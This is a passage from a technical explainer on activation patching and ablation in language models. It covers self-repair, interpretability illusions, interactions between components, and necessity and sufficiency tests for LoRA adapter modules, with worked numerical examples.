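| Erasure | x = 3, f = −3, y = 0 | f = 0, y = 0 |

Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but x had supplied the whole output under self-repair, while under erasure f had already cancelled x, so its net contribution was zero. We can tell the two apart only by comparing f's output in both runs. In Chinchilla, other attention layers did more of the compensating when the ablated attention layer was early. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that stopped erasing, so it would be misleading to say that the attention layers ablated at that depth have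 a backup.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2. Nobody has a settled explanation of why a network would learn to withstand damage that never occurs in normal use.

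*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. Self-repair was common but usually incomplete, though it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the removed head's contribution. The paper traces part of it to a few neurons that normally erase what a head writes, and part to the normalisation step before the unembedding.

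The normalisation effect can occur without a backup component. Suppose the blocks together contribute 40 towards a logit, 10 of it from one head, and the normalisation step divides by 10, giving a logit of 4. Removing the head leaves 30, but it may also shorten the vector. If the model now divides by 9, the logit becomes 3.33. The head's direct contribution was 1, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.67, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

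Because compensation is usually partial, Heimersheim and Nanda expect an important component to remain visible. If self-repair hides 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% can still be large. But the amount of self-repair varies between prompts, so we can't correct for it by dividing every ablation effect by 0.3, and ranking components by their ablation effects can put them in the wrong order. Measuring the direct effect as well helps, though it misses anything a component does through later layers. When we suspect that particular components act as backups, we can also ablate them together with the original component.

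We also have to say which prompt a claim of necessity applies to. In a small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat read a list of four fruits, then a second list that repeated three of them, and had to supply the fourth. The missing fruit was a mango in the clean prompt and an orange in the corrupted one. The logit difference, "Mango" minus "Orange", was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one. Copying the attention output of layer 12 from the clean run into the corrupted run closed 79.9% of this gap. Zeroing the same output in the clean run left 92.6% of the logit difference, but zeroing it in the corrupted run brought the difference to 0.08, almost no preference between the two fruits.

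The experimenter concluded that the layer is redundant under normal conditions and essential when the input is corrupted. But the corrupted prompt is an ordinary prompt for which "Orange" is correct. A simpler reading is that the model needs this attention layer to answer "Orange" on one prompt and doesn't need it to answer "Mango" on the other. With the layer zeroed, the logit difference was still about 8.6 higher on the first prompt than on the second, or 43% of the original gap, so other components also carry information about which fruit is missing. With only one pair of prompts, we can't tell which of the two cases is typical.

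### States that the network never produces

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. An unnatural replacement, such as the zeros used in zero ablation, can make a component look more important than it is, because it can break later computations for reasons unrelated to what the component normally contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer matched prompts partly because activations from another ordinary run tend to stay closer to what the later layers usually receive.

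An activation taken from a matched prompt may be natural on its own but unnatural in combination with the activations left unpatched. Suppose one component represents a landmark's city and another represents its country. After "The Colosseum is in" they represent Rome and Italy, and after "The Louvre is in" they represent Paris and France. If we patch only the city component from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, the later layers receive Rome and France, a combination that may never have appeared in training. If the prediction gets worse, it may be because the prediction depends on the city, or because the later layers respond badly to the contradiction.

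The choice of replacement prompt can also strongly affect the result. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, these removed the layer's direct contribution as intended, but the results for individual replacements varied widely. A test with only one corrupted prompt could easily have used an unusual one.

Random controls help distinguish the loss of particular information from general damage, as they did in the amnesic probing experiments. Similarly, in denoising, if a random replacement of the same size raises the recovery score as much as the original patch did, the rise isn't evidence that the patch carried information about Rome.

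*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends several controls for experiments that edit one feature of an activation. An edit that should change nothing can expose a fault in the procedure. A random edit of equal size shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Researchers can also use replacement values that occur naturally, and measure behaviours that the edit should not affect.

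The survey also describes a problem specific to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation h imperfectly, so h equals the reconstruction plus an error e. If a researcher edits a feature and then puts only the new reconstruction into the network, e is lost too. If losing e lowers the logit difference by 0.5 and removing the feature lowers it by 0.2, the feature will seem to account for a drop of about 0.7. Adding e back after the edit fixes this, but the edited activation may still be one that the network would never produce.

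### A route that the model does not normally take

Some patches do exactly what the researcher hoped and still misidentify the mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this problem in a finer kind of patching. Features often correspond to directions in a component's activations instead of to whole components or single neurons. Researchers therefore sometimes replace only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If v is a direction of length 1, h is the activation in the current run and h′ is the activation in the other run, then

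patched activation = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Their simplest example is a network that returns its input. It computes three hidden values and adds them up with different weights:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The signal travels through h₃. The first value, h₁, varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is always zero. Now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5:

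| What we replace | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as replacing h₃. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 4/√2 times (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is (2, 2, 0). The difference between the runs comes entirely from h₁, but the patch writes half of it into h₂, where it affects the output. No input to this network makes h₂ equal 2. The patch creates a path from input to output that the network doesn't normally use.

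The conditions for such a route are common in transformers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations can't affect its output. Many of these dimensions may still vary with the prompt.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the Mary and John task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) send the name movers a signal to ignore either the first or the second name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the answer. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured what share of the logit difference each patch removed. At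 100% the average logit difference is zero, and above 100% the model tends to give the wrong name the higher logit.

| What they replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
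| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name movers' queries can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but replacing one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, like h₁ in the toy network. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the equivalent test. It was also similar to the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions).

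The researchers tested the trained directions on new names and sentence patterns, so memorising the training examples doesn't fully explain the MLP result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the search didn't depend on what the original weights had learned.

The same problem affects attempts to edit facts. ROME, an editing method from Meng and colleagues, adds the product of two vectors to an MLP's output matrix, which is the same form of change as a rank-1 LoRA. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated these edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by changing the activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the effect almost disappeared. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the fact before the edit.

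Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to calling such directions illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a genuine direction can fail the test. In the toy network, h₃ has the direction (0, 0, 1), which is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which is disconnected from the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects it. Patching along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even h₃ seems to depend on the disconnected part.

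The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula for patching requires, gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so nothing is lost, although Wu and colleagues expect a larger loss. Even with rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish h₃ from the illusory direction in the toy network, because both pass. The network has only one output, so its output depends on only one direction in the hidden values, and removing the part of almost any direction that doesn't affect the output leaves that one. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps more of its effect than h₃ does (40% against 20%). Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, since a rotation of the coordinates would exchange the roles of the directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the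 MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments on real models. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also note that a large relative drop in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. That warning is sound, but GPT-2's average logit difference on this task was about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components share the name signal, so patching one alone need not change the answer.

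The criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and his co-authors trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply force one particular answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two groups largely agree about the measurements on the name task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching along the best direction changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about what an effect like the MLP's would mean. The MLP may carry the name signal along two directions that cancel each other out, so that patching one upsets the balance. Makelov and colleagues can't exclude this, but they consider it unlikely, partly because directions of this kind also appear with random weights. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example as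 a discovery about the network's structure.

Lamsiyah and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues on the main point, that a successful edit of this kind does not identify the natural mechanism. This seems right if the question is how the model ordinarily answers. Replacing the whole MLP activation tests what that block normally passes on, and here it passed on little that helped. The direction can still be useful for controlling the model, as the survey acknowledges. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers send through that position passes through it. The next step they recommend is to check which components write to the direction and which read from it.

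### Effects that depend on another component

Even a component on the model's normal route may not have one fixed effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual patching estimate mixes a component's own effect with interactions, which measure how much that effect depends on the states of other components. In GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John task, this mixing hid some components and exaggerated the importance of others. The paper also considers changing the estimator or patching larger or smaller units, but each remedy fails in its own predictable ways.

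The Colosseum example contains such an interaction, because the same MLP output had a much larger effect in the Louvre run than in the Colosseum run. Patching in both directions reveals the interaction but doesn't show which other component is responsible.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* explains why patching two components one at a time may not be enough to study them as a pair. Suppose an earlier component A feeds a later component B, and we describe their outputs by single numbers, a and b. If we patch A, B recomputes, so b follows from a. If we patch B, a keeps its clean value. When B's response is a straight-line function of a, all the states we can reach lie on two lines, and we learn nothing about the states elsewhere.

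For example, suppose a and b are both 0 in the clean run and B simply copies A, so that b = a unless we patch B. Here are two possible rules for the output y:

- Rule 1: y = a + b
- Rule 2: y = a + b + 3a(b − a)

The extra term in rule 2 is zero whenever b = a and whenever a = 0, so no patch of A alone or B alone can distinguish the rules:

| Experiment | a | b | y under rule 1 | y under rule 2 |
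|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 1 and hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The last two experiments make it possible to calculate the *four-point contrast*. If a₀ and b₀ are the clean values and a₁ and b₁ are the replacements,

contrast = [y(a₁, b₁) − y(a₁, b₀)] − [y(a₀, b₁) − y(a₀, b₀)]

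The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect while A is clean. Under rule 1 the contrast is (3 − 1) − (2 − 0) = 0, so B's effect is the same in both cases. Under rule 2 it is (6 + 2) − (2 − 0) = 6. The contrast can be zero for one pair of replacement values and nonzero for another, so we have to test a range of pairs.

The number of rules that single patches leave open grows quickly with the number of components. A cubic polynomial in a and b has 10 coefficients, but data from the two lines supply only 7 independent constraints, leaving 30% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five components, the cubic has 56 coefficients and straight-line connections supply only 16 constraints, leaving 71.4% undetermined. Curved connections can make hidden interactions harder to construct. In the paper's idealised softmax example, no polynomial interaction remains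 completely hidden.

In real models, recomputed states scatter around the line, so single patches give some information about the interaction. But in most of the 185 runs mentioned earlier, the predicted interaction would have been much easier to detect by patching both components together, and in 180 of them this advantage was greater than for 95% of randomly chosen interactions. These figures describe what the experiments could have detected, not whether the models contain such interactions.

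The comparison between single and joint patching also depends on using the same range of replacement values for both. In an earlier version, the single patches went beyond the natural values by half the distance between the clean and replacement activations, but the joint patches didn't. Joint patching then seemed worse at detecting some interactions in 105 of 185 runs. When both used the same values, the number fell to 9.

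A separate experiment measured the contrast directly in GPT-2 small. It paired four of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name with the three name movers. For each pair, the researchers set the two heads' outputs to 256 chosen combinations. Across 31 usable runs on three prompts, changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size (as a root mean square over the combinations). The largest deviation in each run had a median of 17.4%.

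So on this connection, a name mover's measured effect mostly carries over. But forcing the name mover's output excludes the best-known way the earlier heads influence it, which is by changing where it attends and therefore what it writes. The experiment tested only whether the two outputs have roughly additive effects on the answer once both are fixed. Rough additivity is less surprising than it may sound, since the residual stream adds up the outputs of all heads.

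The researchers preregistered their criteria and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from 8 sentence patterns. The typical contrast was below 0.10 logits for every pattern, and below 1% of the full range over which patching the name mover moved the logit difference. That range was much wider than the typical effect (about 6.5 times as wide in the first experiment), so the 1% limit is less strict than it looks.

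The comparison with control heads remains unresolved. The controls paired the name movers with early heads that have no known role in the task. In the repeat, the contrast was more than ten times the numerical noise in all 281 usable runs on the known connections but in only 111 of 268 control runs, so most control contrasts were too small to measure reliably by that standard. Even with better measurements, the control heads would differ from the heads under test in depth as well as role, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 instead of 7 and 8. The researchers had required the result to meet every registered criterion, so they still describe it as exploratory.

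The missing measurements were hard to replace with a model. The researchers fitted a cubic formula to the single patches and used it to predict the contrasts, but its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting no interaction. It seems safer to test a claim about changing two components together by changing both at once.

### Which causal claims are definitive?

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, write that activation patching allows researchers to make "definitive causal claims". For the intervention itself, this is right. The two runs are identical up to the point where the researcher replaces an activation, so if the logit difference then rises from −2 to 2.5, the replacement caused the rise. Few experiments in medicine or psychology have such good control over everything else.

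The textbook goes further and treats a recovery score near 1 as a sign that the patched part is a sufficient causal mediator. The toy network is a counterexample for directions, because patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives a recovery score of exactly 1 although the network never sends its signal along that direction. For a whole component, a high score does show sufficiency in that corrupted run, but the component may only be passing on earlier results, as in the Nobel circuit.

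A small noising effect is weak evidence that a component is unused, because compensation by other components can hide most of its contribution. A large effect is stronger evidence that the component is used, since compensation would usually have reduced it. If the replacement activation also came from a matched prompt, and random replacements of the same size did much less damage, the model very probably relies on that component on prompts like those tested.

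## How are the tests applied to an adapter?

In the experiments so far, we ran one model on two prompts. To study an adapter, we instead run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt, so any difference between their activations comes from the fine-tuning.

### One prompt, two models

Suppose a LoRA adapter makes a model answer in German, and we give the same English question to the model with and without the adapter. Because the inputs are identical, the token positions always line up and we don't have to find a matched prompt. But fine-tuning usually changes more than one behaviour. If the German answers are also shorter, a patch may transfer the brevity along with the language, so we need a score that measures only the language. As with patching between two prompts, the comparison also misses any component that does the same thing in both runs.

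Both models process the same text only until their answers first differ. To keep the comparison exact after that point, researchers can give both models the same answer text and compare their predictions at every token. They can also let the patched model write freely and score the result, which measures the behaviour a user would see.

A LoRA adapter normally consists of many modules, with one pair of matrices A and B for each weight matrix it modifies. In Qwen3-8B, an adapter on all seven matrices in each of the 36 layers has 252 modules. To test whether a module is necessary, we remove it from the full adapter. To test whether it is sufficient, we add it alone to the base model:

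necessity = (full − full without the module) / (full − base)

sufficiency = (base with the module − base) / (full − base)

"Full" is the behaviour's score with the whole adapter on, and "base" is its score with the adapter off. The formulas are the earlier noising and recovery scores, with the base model in place of the corrupted prompt.

*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a model fine-tuned to rank search results and calls the two tests "omit" and "keep" ablations. Its keep tests on attention modules also left the MLP adapters on. They therefore tested sufficiency in a base model that already had the MLP adapters, and the reported gains over the plain base model include whatever those adapters contribute on their own.

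### Two modules that depend on each other

A small example shows how the two scores are related. The base model computes h = 1 and then y = h. Module u adds 1 to h. Module v, in the next layer, takes h as input and adds 2h to y.

| Modules switched on | h | y |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1 | 1 |
| u | 2 | 2 |
| v | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| u and v (full adapter) | 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The full adapter raises y by 5. Removing u lowers y from 6 to 3, so the necessity of u is 3/5 = 0.6. Removing v lowers y from 6 to 2, so the necessity of v is 4/5 = 0.8. Adding only u to the base model raises y by 1, and adding only v raises it by 2, so their sufficiency scores are 1/5 = 0.2 and 2/5 = 0.4.

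For both modules, necessity exceeds sufficiency by 0.4. To see why, let y₀ be the result with neither module, y_u and y_v the results with one, and y_uv the result with both. Then

necessity of u − sufficiency of u = [(y_uv − y_v) − (y_u − y₀)] / (y_uv − y₀)

The numerator is the four-point contrast from the previous section, with each module either on or off. It measures the interaction, which is how much more u adds when v is on than when v is off. Here it equals (6 − 3) − (2 − 1) = 2. The denominator is the total effect, 5, so the difference is 2/5. Exchanging u and v leaves the formula unchanged, so the difference is the same for both.

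The interaction also explains why neither kind of score adds up to 1. The sufficiency scores add up to 0.6 because they exclude the interaction, while the necessity scores add up to 1.4 because they include it twice.

When two modules duplicate each other's effects, the interaction is negative. If y were 1 with neither module, 5 with either alone and 6 with both, each module would have a sufficiency of 0.8 and a necessity of only 0.2. The interaction would be (6 − 5) − (5 − 1) = −3, or −3/5 of the total effect.

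The same identity holds for an adapter with 252 modules if we treat the other 251 as one large module. The difference between a module's two scores then gives its interaction with all the others together. We can't tell from it which of them are responsible, and positive and negative interactions can cancel out. Testing every pair would mean examining 31,626 of them.

### Four interventions on the same module

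Researchers can intervene on a module like v in at least four ways, which give quite different results:

| Intervention | Effect on y | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Switch v off in the fine-tuned model | falls from 6 to 2 | 0.8 lost |
| Attach v alone to the base model | rises from 1 to 3 | 0.4 recovered |
| Add v's recorded output to the base model | rises from 1 to 5 | 0.8 recovered |
| Copy the whole of y from the fine-tuned model into the base model | rises from 1 to 6 | 1.0 recovered |

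To switch a module off, researchers set its matrix B to zero, so that B A x is zero for every input x. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) does this to every module in a range of layers and leaves the base weights and all other modules unchanged. It restores the original values of B after each measurement so that one test can't affect the next.

Zero is a better replacement value for a LoRA module's output than for an ordinary attention head's, because a LoRA module contributes exactly zero in the base model. However, training adjusted the remaining modules alongside the removed one, so the partly adapted model is still a combination that nobody trained.

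Attaching v alone tests what its weights can do with the base model's input. Here h = 1, so v adds 2. To test the recorded output, we run the fine-tuned model, save what v adds there, and add the saved value in the base run. In the fine-tuned model u has already raised h to 2, so the recorded output is 4. The score of 0.8 shows that this output is enough to restore most of the behaviour, but v's weights couldn't have produced it in the base model, because half of it depends on u.

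Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write a rank-1 LoRA in a way that makes the difference clear. With rank 1, A reduces to a single row a and B to a single column b, so the module adds

(a · x) b

A rank-1 adapter's output has a fixed direction b and a strength a · x that depends on the input. A recording keeps the strength from the fine-tuned run, while an attached module recalculates it from the base model's input. A higher-rank adapter has several directions, each with its own strength, so the direction of the total can change too.

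We can also do the reverse and put v's output in the base model, 2, into the fine-tuned run. Then y falls from 6 to 4. This drop of 2 is the interaction again, and since we changed only v's output, we know that u and v interact because u changes v's input. Switching modules on and off gives the size of an interaction but doesn't show how it arises.

The score for the recorded output matches the necessity test's score here only because nothing comes after v. In a real network, later layers and their modules would respond, so the two scores could differ.

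Replacing a whole activation across models is the least specific of the four interventions. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced it under the name cross-model activation patching. For a single weight matrix W, we can write out exactly what such a patch copies. Let x be the matrix's input in the base model, x′ its input in the fine-tuned model, and D = s B A the change that the adapter makes to W. The two outputs differ by

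(W + D) x′ − W x = W (x′ − x) + D x + D (x′ − x)

In the example, W = 1, D = 2, x = 1 and x′ = 2. The attached module adds D x, which is 2. A recording of the module's output contains D x and D (x′ − x), which are 2 each and add up to 4. The whole activation also contains W (x′ − x), which is 1 and is the base model's ordinary response to a changed input.

### An important activation with unchanged weights

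The term W (x′ − x) doesn't involve D, so it can be large even if training never changed the matrix. Suppose the adapter in the example consists only of u, without v, and so raises y from 1 to 2. Copying y from the fine-tuned model into the base model restores this effect completely, even though the weights that compute y from h are the same in both models.

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) ran an experiment with the same structure in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the query, key and value matrices only, so no MLP block had an adapter. They then ran the adapted model, replaced one block's output with its output from a run with the adapter off, and measured how much the probability of the predicted token changed. The MLP blocks accounted for 62% to 64% of the summed effects of all blocks on three datasets, and the attention blocks accounted for the rest.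 The adapters change what attention adds to the residual stream, and the MLP blocks respond to that change with their original weights.

The MLP blocks' share was already 56% to 60% in a reference measurement without any LoRA. Most of their share may therefore reflect how strongly this model's predictions depend on MLP blocks in general. Either way, anyone who used the activations with the largest effects to find the weights that training had changed would look mainly in the MLP blocks, even though training had not changed any weights there.

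### Where a fact passes and where an edit works

A similar confusion arose earlier in research on editing facts. Meng and colleagues chose the layer for their ROME edits partly from the average results of causal tracing, because they assumed that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and measured how much of the original probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited that layer with ROME to make the model give a chosen false answer, and measured how close the edit brought that answer's probability to 1. If causal tracing finds the best place to edit, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13,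 and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

There was little left for tracing to explain, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of what the choice of layer explains is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the others. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other versions of the task, for which the choice of layer explained much less (58.5% on average over all the combinations), but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Its best result came when the edit had to restore the right answer on a noised prompt, which is very close to what tracing itself measures.

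Causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes during a run, whereas an edit tests whether new weights in some layer could override that information. Many layers could hold such an override, including layers that contribute little to the original answer, so Hase and colleagues don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

Wang and Veitch found the same problem with attention heads. In Alpaca-7B, they used probes to pick the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated truthful answers from false ones. Steering these heads along a simple average difference made the model's answers more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often did nothing noticeable. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using a restricted rank-1 LoRA, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. The steering result is therefore weaker evidence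 than it appears that the 16 heads are special. When they trained edits for 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits worked as well as an edit to the whole model, and none of those five heads had high probing accuracy.

Wang and Veitch restricted where their "single-head" edit adds its output, but its strength, a · x, still depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit that uses so much information might work in many places. Their result still shows why successful training at a location is weak evidence that the behaviour was there before. Likewise, if we train a new adapter on one layer and it learns to answer in German, we know that the layer can support such an adapter, but not whether an existing adapter, trained on all layers, depends on its module there.

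### Weight Patching

To find out which changed weights produce a behaviour, we have to copy weights from one model to another. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairs of models with the same architecture, such as Llama 3.2 3B and its instruction-tuned version. It copies one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model and runs the patched model on an unchanged prompt. Attaching a single LoRA module to the base model is the same operation, because it replaces one weight matrix W with W + s B A and leaves the rest of the base model unchanged.

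The components are attention heads and single MLP neurons. For a neuron, Sun and colleagues move all the weights that determine when it responds and what it adds to the residual stream. For a head, they move the query and output weights but not the key and value weights, because several heads share those in many recent models.

Their example is instruction following, where the score can't be a logit difference because an instruction such as "use no commas" governs the whole answer. They use an internal measure instead. They run the fine-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and average the difference between the residual streams at one position. This gives a direction v for the instruction. They take it from the layer where adding it to the base model best restores the behaviour. The score F is the similarity between a model's state at that layer and v. The effect of moving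 the weights of component c is then

E_w(c) = average over prompts of [F(base with c's new weights) − F(base)] / [F(fine-tuned) − F(base)]

For comparison, E_a(c) is defined in the same way, except that c's activation is copied instead of its weights. Both are sufficiency scores. If we use y as the score in the two-module example and treat the step that computes y as the component, E_w is 0.4 and E_a is 1.

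The experiments used six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. On the task of writing only in capital letters, copying activations mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers and some nearby neurons, while moving weights identified neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the top heads badly damaged performance, but giving the base model those heads' new weights restored little of that performance. Ablating the early neurons did more damage, and moving their weights restored much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that training changed the early neurons to produce a signal about the instruction, which the middle heads then collect and pass on.

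Because the comparison restores weights, it somewhat favours weight patching over the other method, which never ranked the heads by their weights. But the result for the heads fits the formula above. Their activations can change greatly because their inputs have changed, and moving the heads' weights doesn't move those inputs.

To connect the two groups, the researchers traced each of the top 20 heads back to the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supported it. On average, 34% to 37% of these neurons were also among the neurons weight patching ranked highest, and for the best-matching head 54% to 57% were. Random sets of neurons would overlap by less than 1%. However, both rankings come from multiplying the same weight changes by closely related gradients, so some overlap would be likely even if the proposed account were wrong.

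The gradients come from a shortcut like attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the weight changes at once. Exact weight patching of every neuron took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one, while the estimates took 6 and 28 seconds. The estimates become less reliable as the models grow, picking out 80% of the exact method's top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest.

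The method may also favour early components. When we move an early neuron's weights into the base model, the neuron receives nearly the same input as in the fine-tuned model, so it can work as it did there. A late neuron may receive a very different input, because the earlier weights are still the base model's. This happens to v, which recovers 0.4 when attached alone but contributes 0.8 in the full model. The ablation results support a real role for the early neurons, but a late component could score low simply because it needs the earlier changes. Sun and colleagues studied only the six tasks for which they could extract a reliable direction, so instructions that the model represents more diffusely may work differently.

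They also used the scores to merge three models fine-tuned for code, mathematics and instructions, giving each model more weight in the components where it scored highest. The merged model averaged 37.8 over six benchmarks, compared with 33.4 for a plain average of the three models and 37.0 for the best earlier method. This result is useful, but given the findings of Hase and colleagues, successful merging doesn't prove that the scores identified the right components.

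### Controls for adapter tests

Attaching a module may change a model's behaviour simply because it changes the weights by a large amount. To check this, we can attach a random module of the same size. The usual measure of size is the norm of D, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. We draw random matrices A and B, scale them until their product has the same norm, and run the same test. Matching the size of the module's output on real prompts as well is safer, because a random A may respond weakly to the states the model produces. The random module would then have too little effect to be a fair control, even with the same norm.

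The norm of a weight change is, by itself, a poor guide to its importance. *Frames2LoRA* (2026) describes a system that generates a LoRA from a video so that a vision-language model can answer questions about it. Removing the large weight changes in some early layers barely affected the score, while removing the changes in several later layers lowered it more.

When a claim is about a location, the control should be a random location. Prakash and colleagues compared their circuit of attention heads with random circuits that had the same number of heads at each position, and the random circuits had almost zero accuracy. If the edit is trained at the chosen location, separate edits should also be trained at the random locations. Wang and Veitch's results show that this matters, because a comparison based on simple steering had misleadingly made the chosen heads look special.

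Testing modules one at a time is not enough, because other modules may duplicate their work or depend on them. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) switched off each module separately, then each layer, and finally all the MLP modules or all the attention modules together. Sun and colleagues found that ablating a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse, although no single neuron in the set accounted for the behaviour. A group should also be reported with both its necessity and sufficiency scores. In the two-module example, ranking modules by sufficiency alone would give u a score of only 0.2, even though the full adapter loses 0.6 of its effect without u.

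Choosing modules and testing them on the same prompts exaggerates their effects. With 252 modules and a small set of prompts, the highest score is probably partly due to chance. Choosing the modules on one set of prompts and reporting their scores on another avoids this. Sun and colleagues prevented the same problem with instruction directions by using one half of their data to find the directions and the other half to study the components.

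Small test sets also make it hard to rank groups with similar scores. In *From LoRA to Language* (2026), one adapter won 90% of 60 development games and its MLP modules alone won 92%, a difference of one game. Generating more answers per prompt helps less than it seems, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) sampled 20 answers per prompt but calculated their margins of error by resampling whole prompts.

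Finally, we have to check that the model still writes coherent text. If an adapter makes a model refuse harmless requests and we switch off a module, the refusals may stop because the model now answers or because it produces nonsense. A program that only searches for refusals would count both as success. Loos and Eberle had a language model grade the coherence of answers for some of their tasks, and they scanned all answers for endless repetition. Most of their interventions did little harm. But on a task of turning English requests into a structured form, replacing the fine-tuned model's whole KV cache with the base model's caused endless repetition in 17% to 41% of answers. In those answers, the model may have lost the trained skill partly because its output broke down generally.

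## Which parts of an adapter have proved necessary or sufficient?

In early work on adapters, Houlsby and colleagues trained bottleneck adapters for the 12-layer version of BERT, then removed them from every run of neighbouring layers, from single layers to the whole network, without retraining the rest. They did this for MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and CoLA, in which it judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

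### One layer's adapters and all of them

Removing the adapters from any single layer lowered accuracy by at most 2%. Removing all of them lowered it to 37% on MNLI and 69% on CoLA, the scores a model gets by always giving the most common answer. On MNLI, that was a drop of about 47 points, from about 84%. The drops from removing the adapters in each of the twelve layers separately add up to at most 24 points, about half as much.

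Redundancy would explain the shortfall. If the adapters in different layers have similar effects, the rest can compensate for any that are missing, and the interaction between them is negative. Later layers may also adjust when adapters are missing, as they do in self-repair.

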